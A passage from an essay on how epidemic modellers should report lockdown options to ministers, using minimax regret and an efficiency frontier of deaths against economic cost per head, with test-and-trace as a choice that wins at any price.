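| £777,000 | £0 | £0 |
| £2 million | £4,200 | £0 |

Designing the strict lockdown for a price of £2 million from the start would save only another £52 per person, so choosing the right kind of policy matters far more than fine-tuning it.

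A cautious government might choose the policy with the smaller maximum regret, which here is the strict one (£1,800 against £4,200). If the government assigned probabilities to the two extreme prices, the strict policy would have the lower expected regret as long as the £2 million price had a probability of at least 30%.

Minimising the maximum regret still depends on a choice of prices. When there are two policies and the break-even price lies within the range, it gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range as the price, so whoever picks the range can decide the result. The midpoint here is £1.125 million, well above the break-even price. If the highest price in the table were £1.2 million instead of £2 million, the lenient policy would have the smaller maximum regret.

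The table also leaves out other policies. Suppose a compromise led to 80,000 deaths and cost £4,150 a head. No price would make it the best of the three, because it lies in the dent in the efficiency frontier. But its regret would be £1,575 at the low price and £772 at the high one, so its maximum regret would be smaller than either extreme's. Choosing between the extremes by lottery would do slightly better on average, though a prime minister would be unlikely to announce one.

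The figures come from one epidemic model without vaccination, so they do not show whether Britain's lockdown in January 2021 was justified. A fuller table would add rows for different infection rates, levels of compliance and vaccine dates.

### Reporting a frontier

A modeller who reports one optimum gives ministers an answer without showing how much it depends on the price. It is more useful to report several policies along the efficiency frontier, with the prices at which each is best. For the three published runs, a report could look like this:

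| Full lockdown | Deaths | Economic cost per head | Best of the three if a death costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 272,000 | £1,857 | Less than £777,000 |
| Nearly 100 days | 41,000 | £4,541 | £777,000 to £1.26 million |
| 105 days | 36,000 | £4,630 | More than £1.26 million |

The last column shows ministers what they would have to believe to prefer each policy. A complete table would add the peak number of hospital patients and the groups that bear most of the burden. It would also include compromises from the dent, marked as policies that would not be optimal at any fixed price. Maciejowski and colleagues computed these by fixing either the number of deaths or the economic cost and minimising the other.

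Reporting deaths and costs separately can also reveal choices that do not depend on the price put on a life. In the same model, adding test and trace shortened the full lockdown from 105 days to 55 and reduced deaths from 36,000 to 25,000. The economic cost fell from £4,630 to £4,053 a head, even after including £550 for the tracing system. If the assumptions about tracing are right, the version with tracing is better whatever that price is, and ministers can agree to it even if they disagree about the value of life.

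One objection is that a menu of options leaves ministers with the hardest part of the problem, choosing between options with 41,000 and 272,000 deaths. They asked for advice because they were short of time and did not understand the models. Some will prefer a single recommendation because it lets them say that they followed the science.

But a single recommendation also depends on a price. An unelected modeller chooses it instead of the minister, and the public may never learn that anyone made a choice. The menu can be short, and the modeller can mark the policy that follows from the Treasury's official price, so a minister with no time to consider the question still has a default.

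A better objection is that whoever writes a menu of policies can steer the choice. Placing a compromise between two frightening extremes makes it look sensible, even if one extreme or the other is better at every price. Showing the range of prices at which each policy is best makes this harder, since the compromise would have no such range. Publishing the code would also help, because other groups could then add missing policies.
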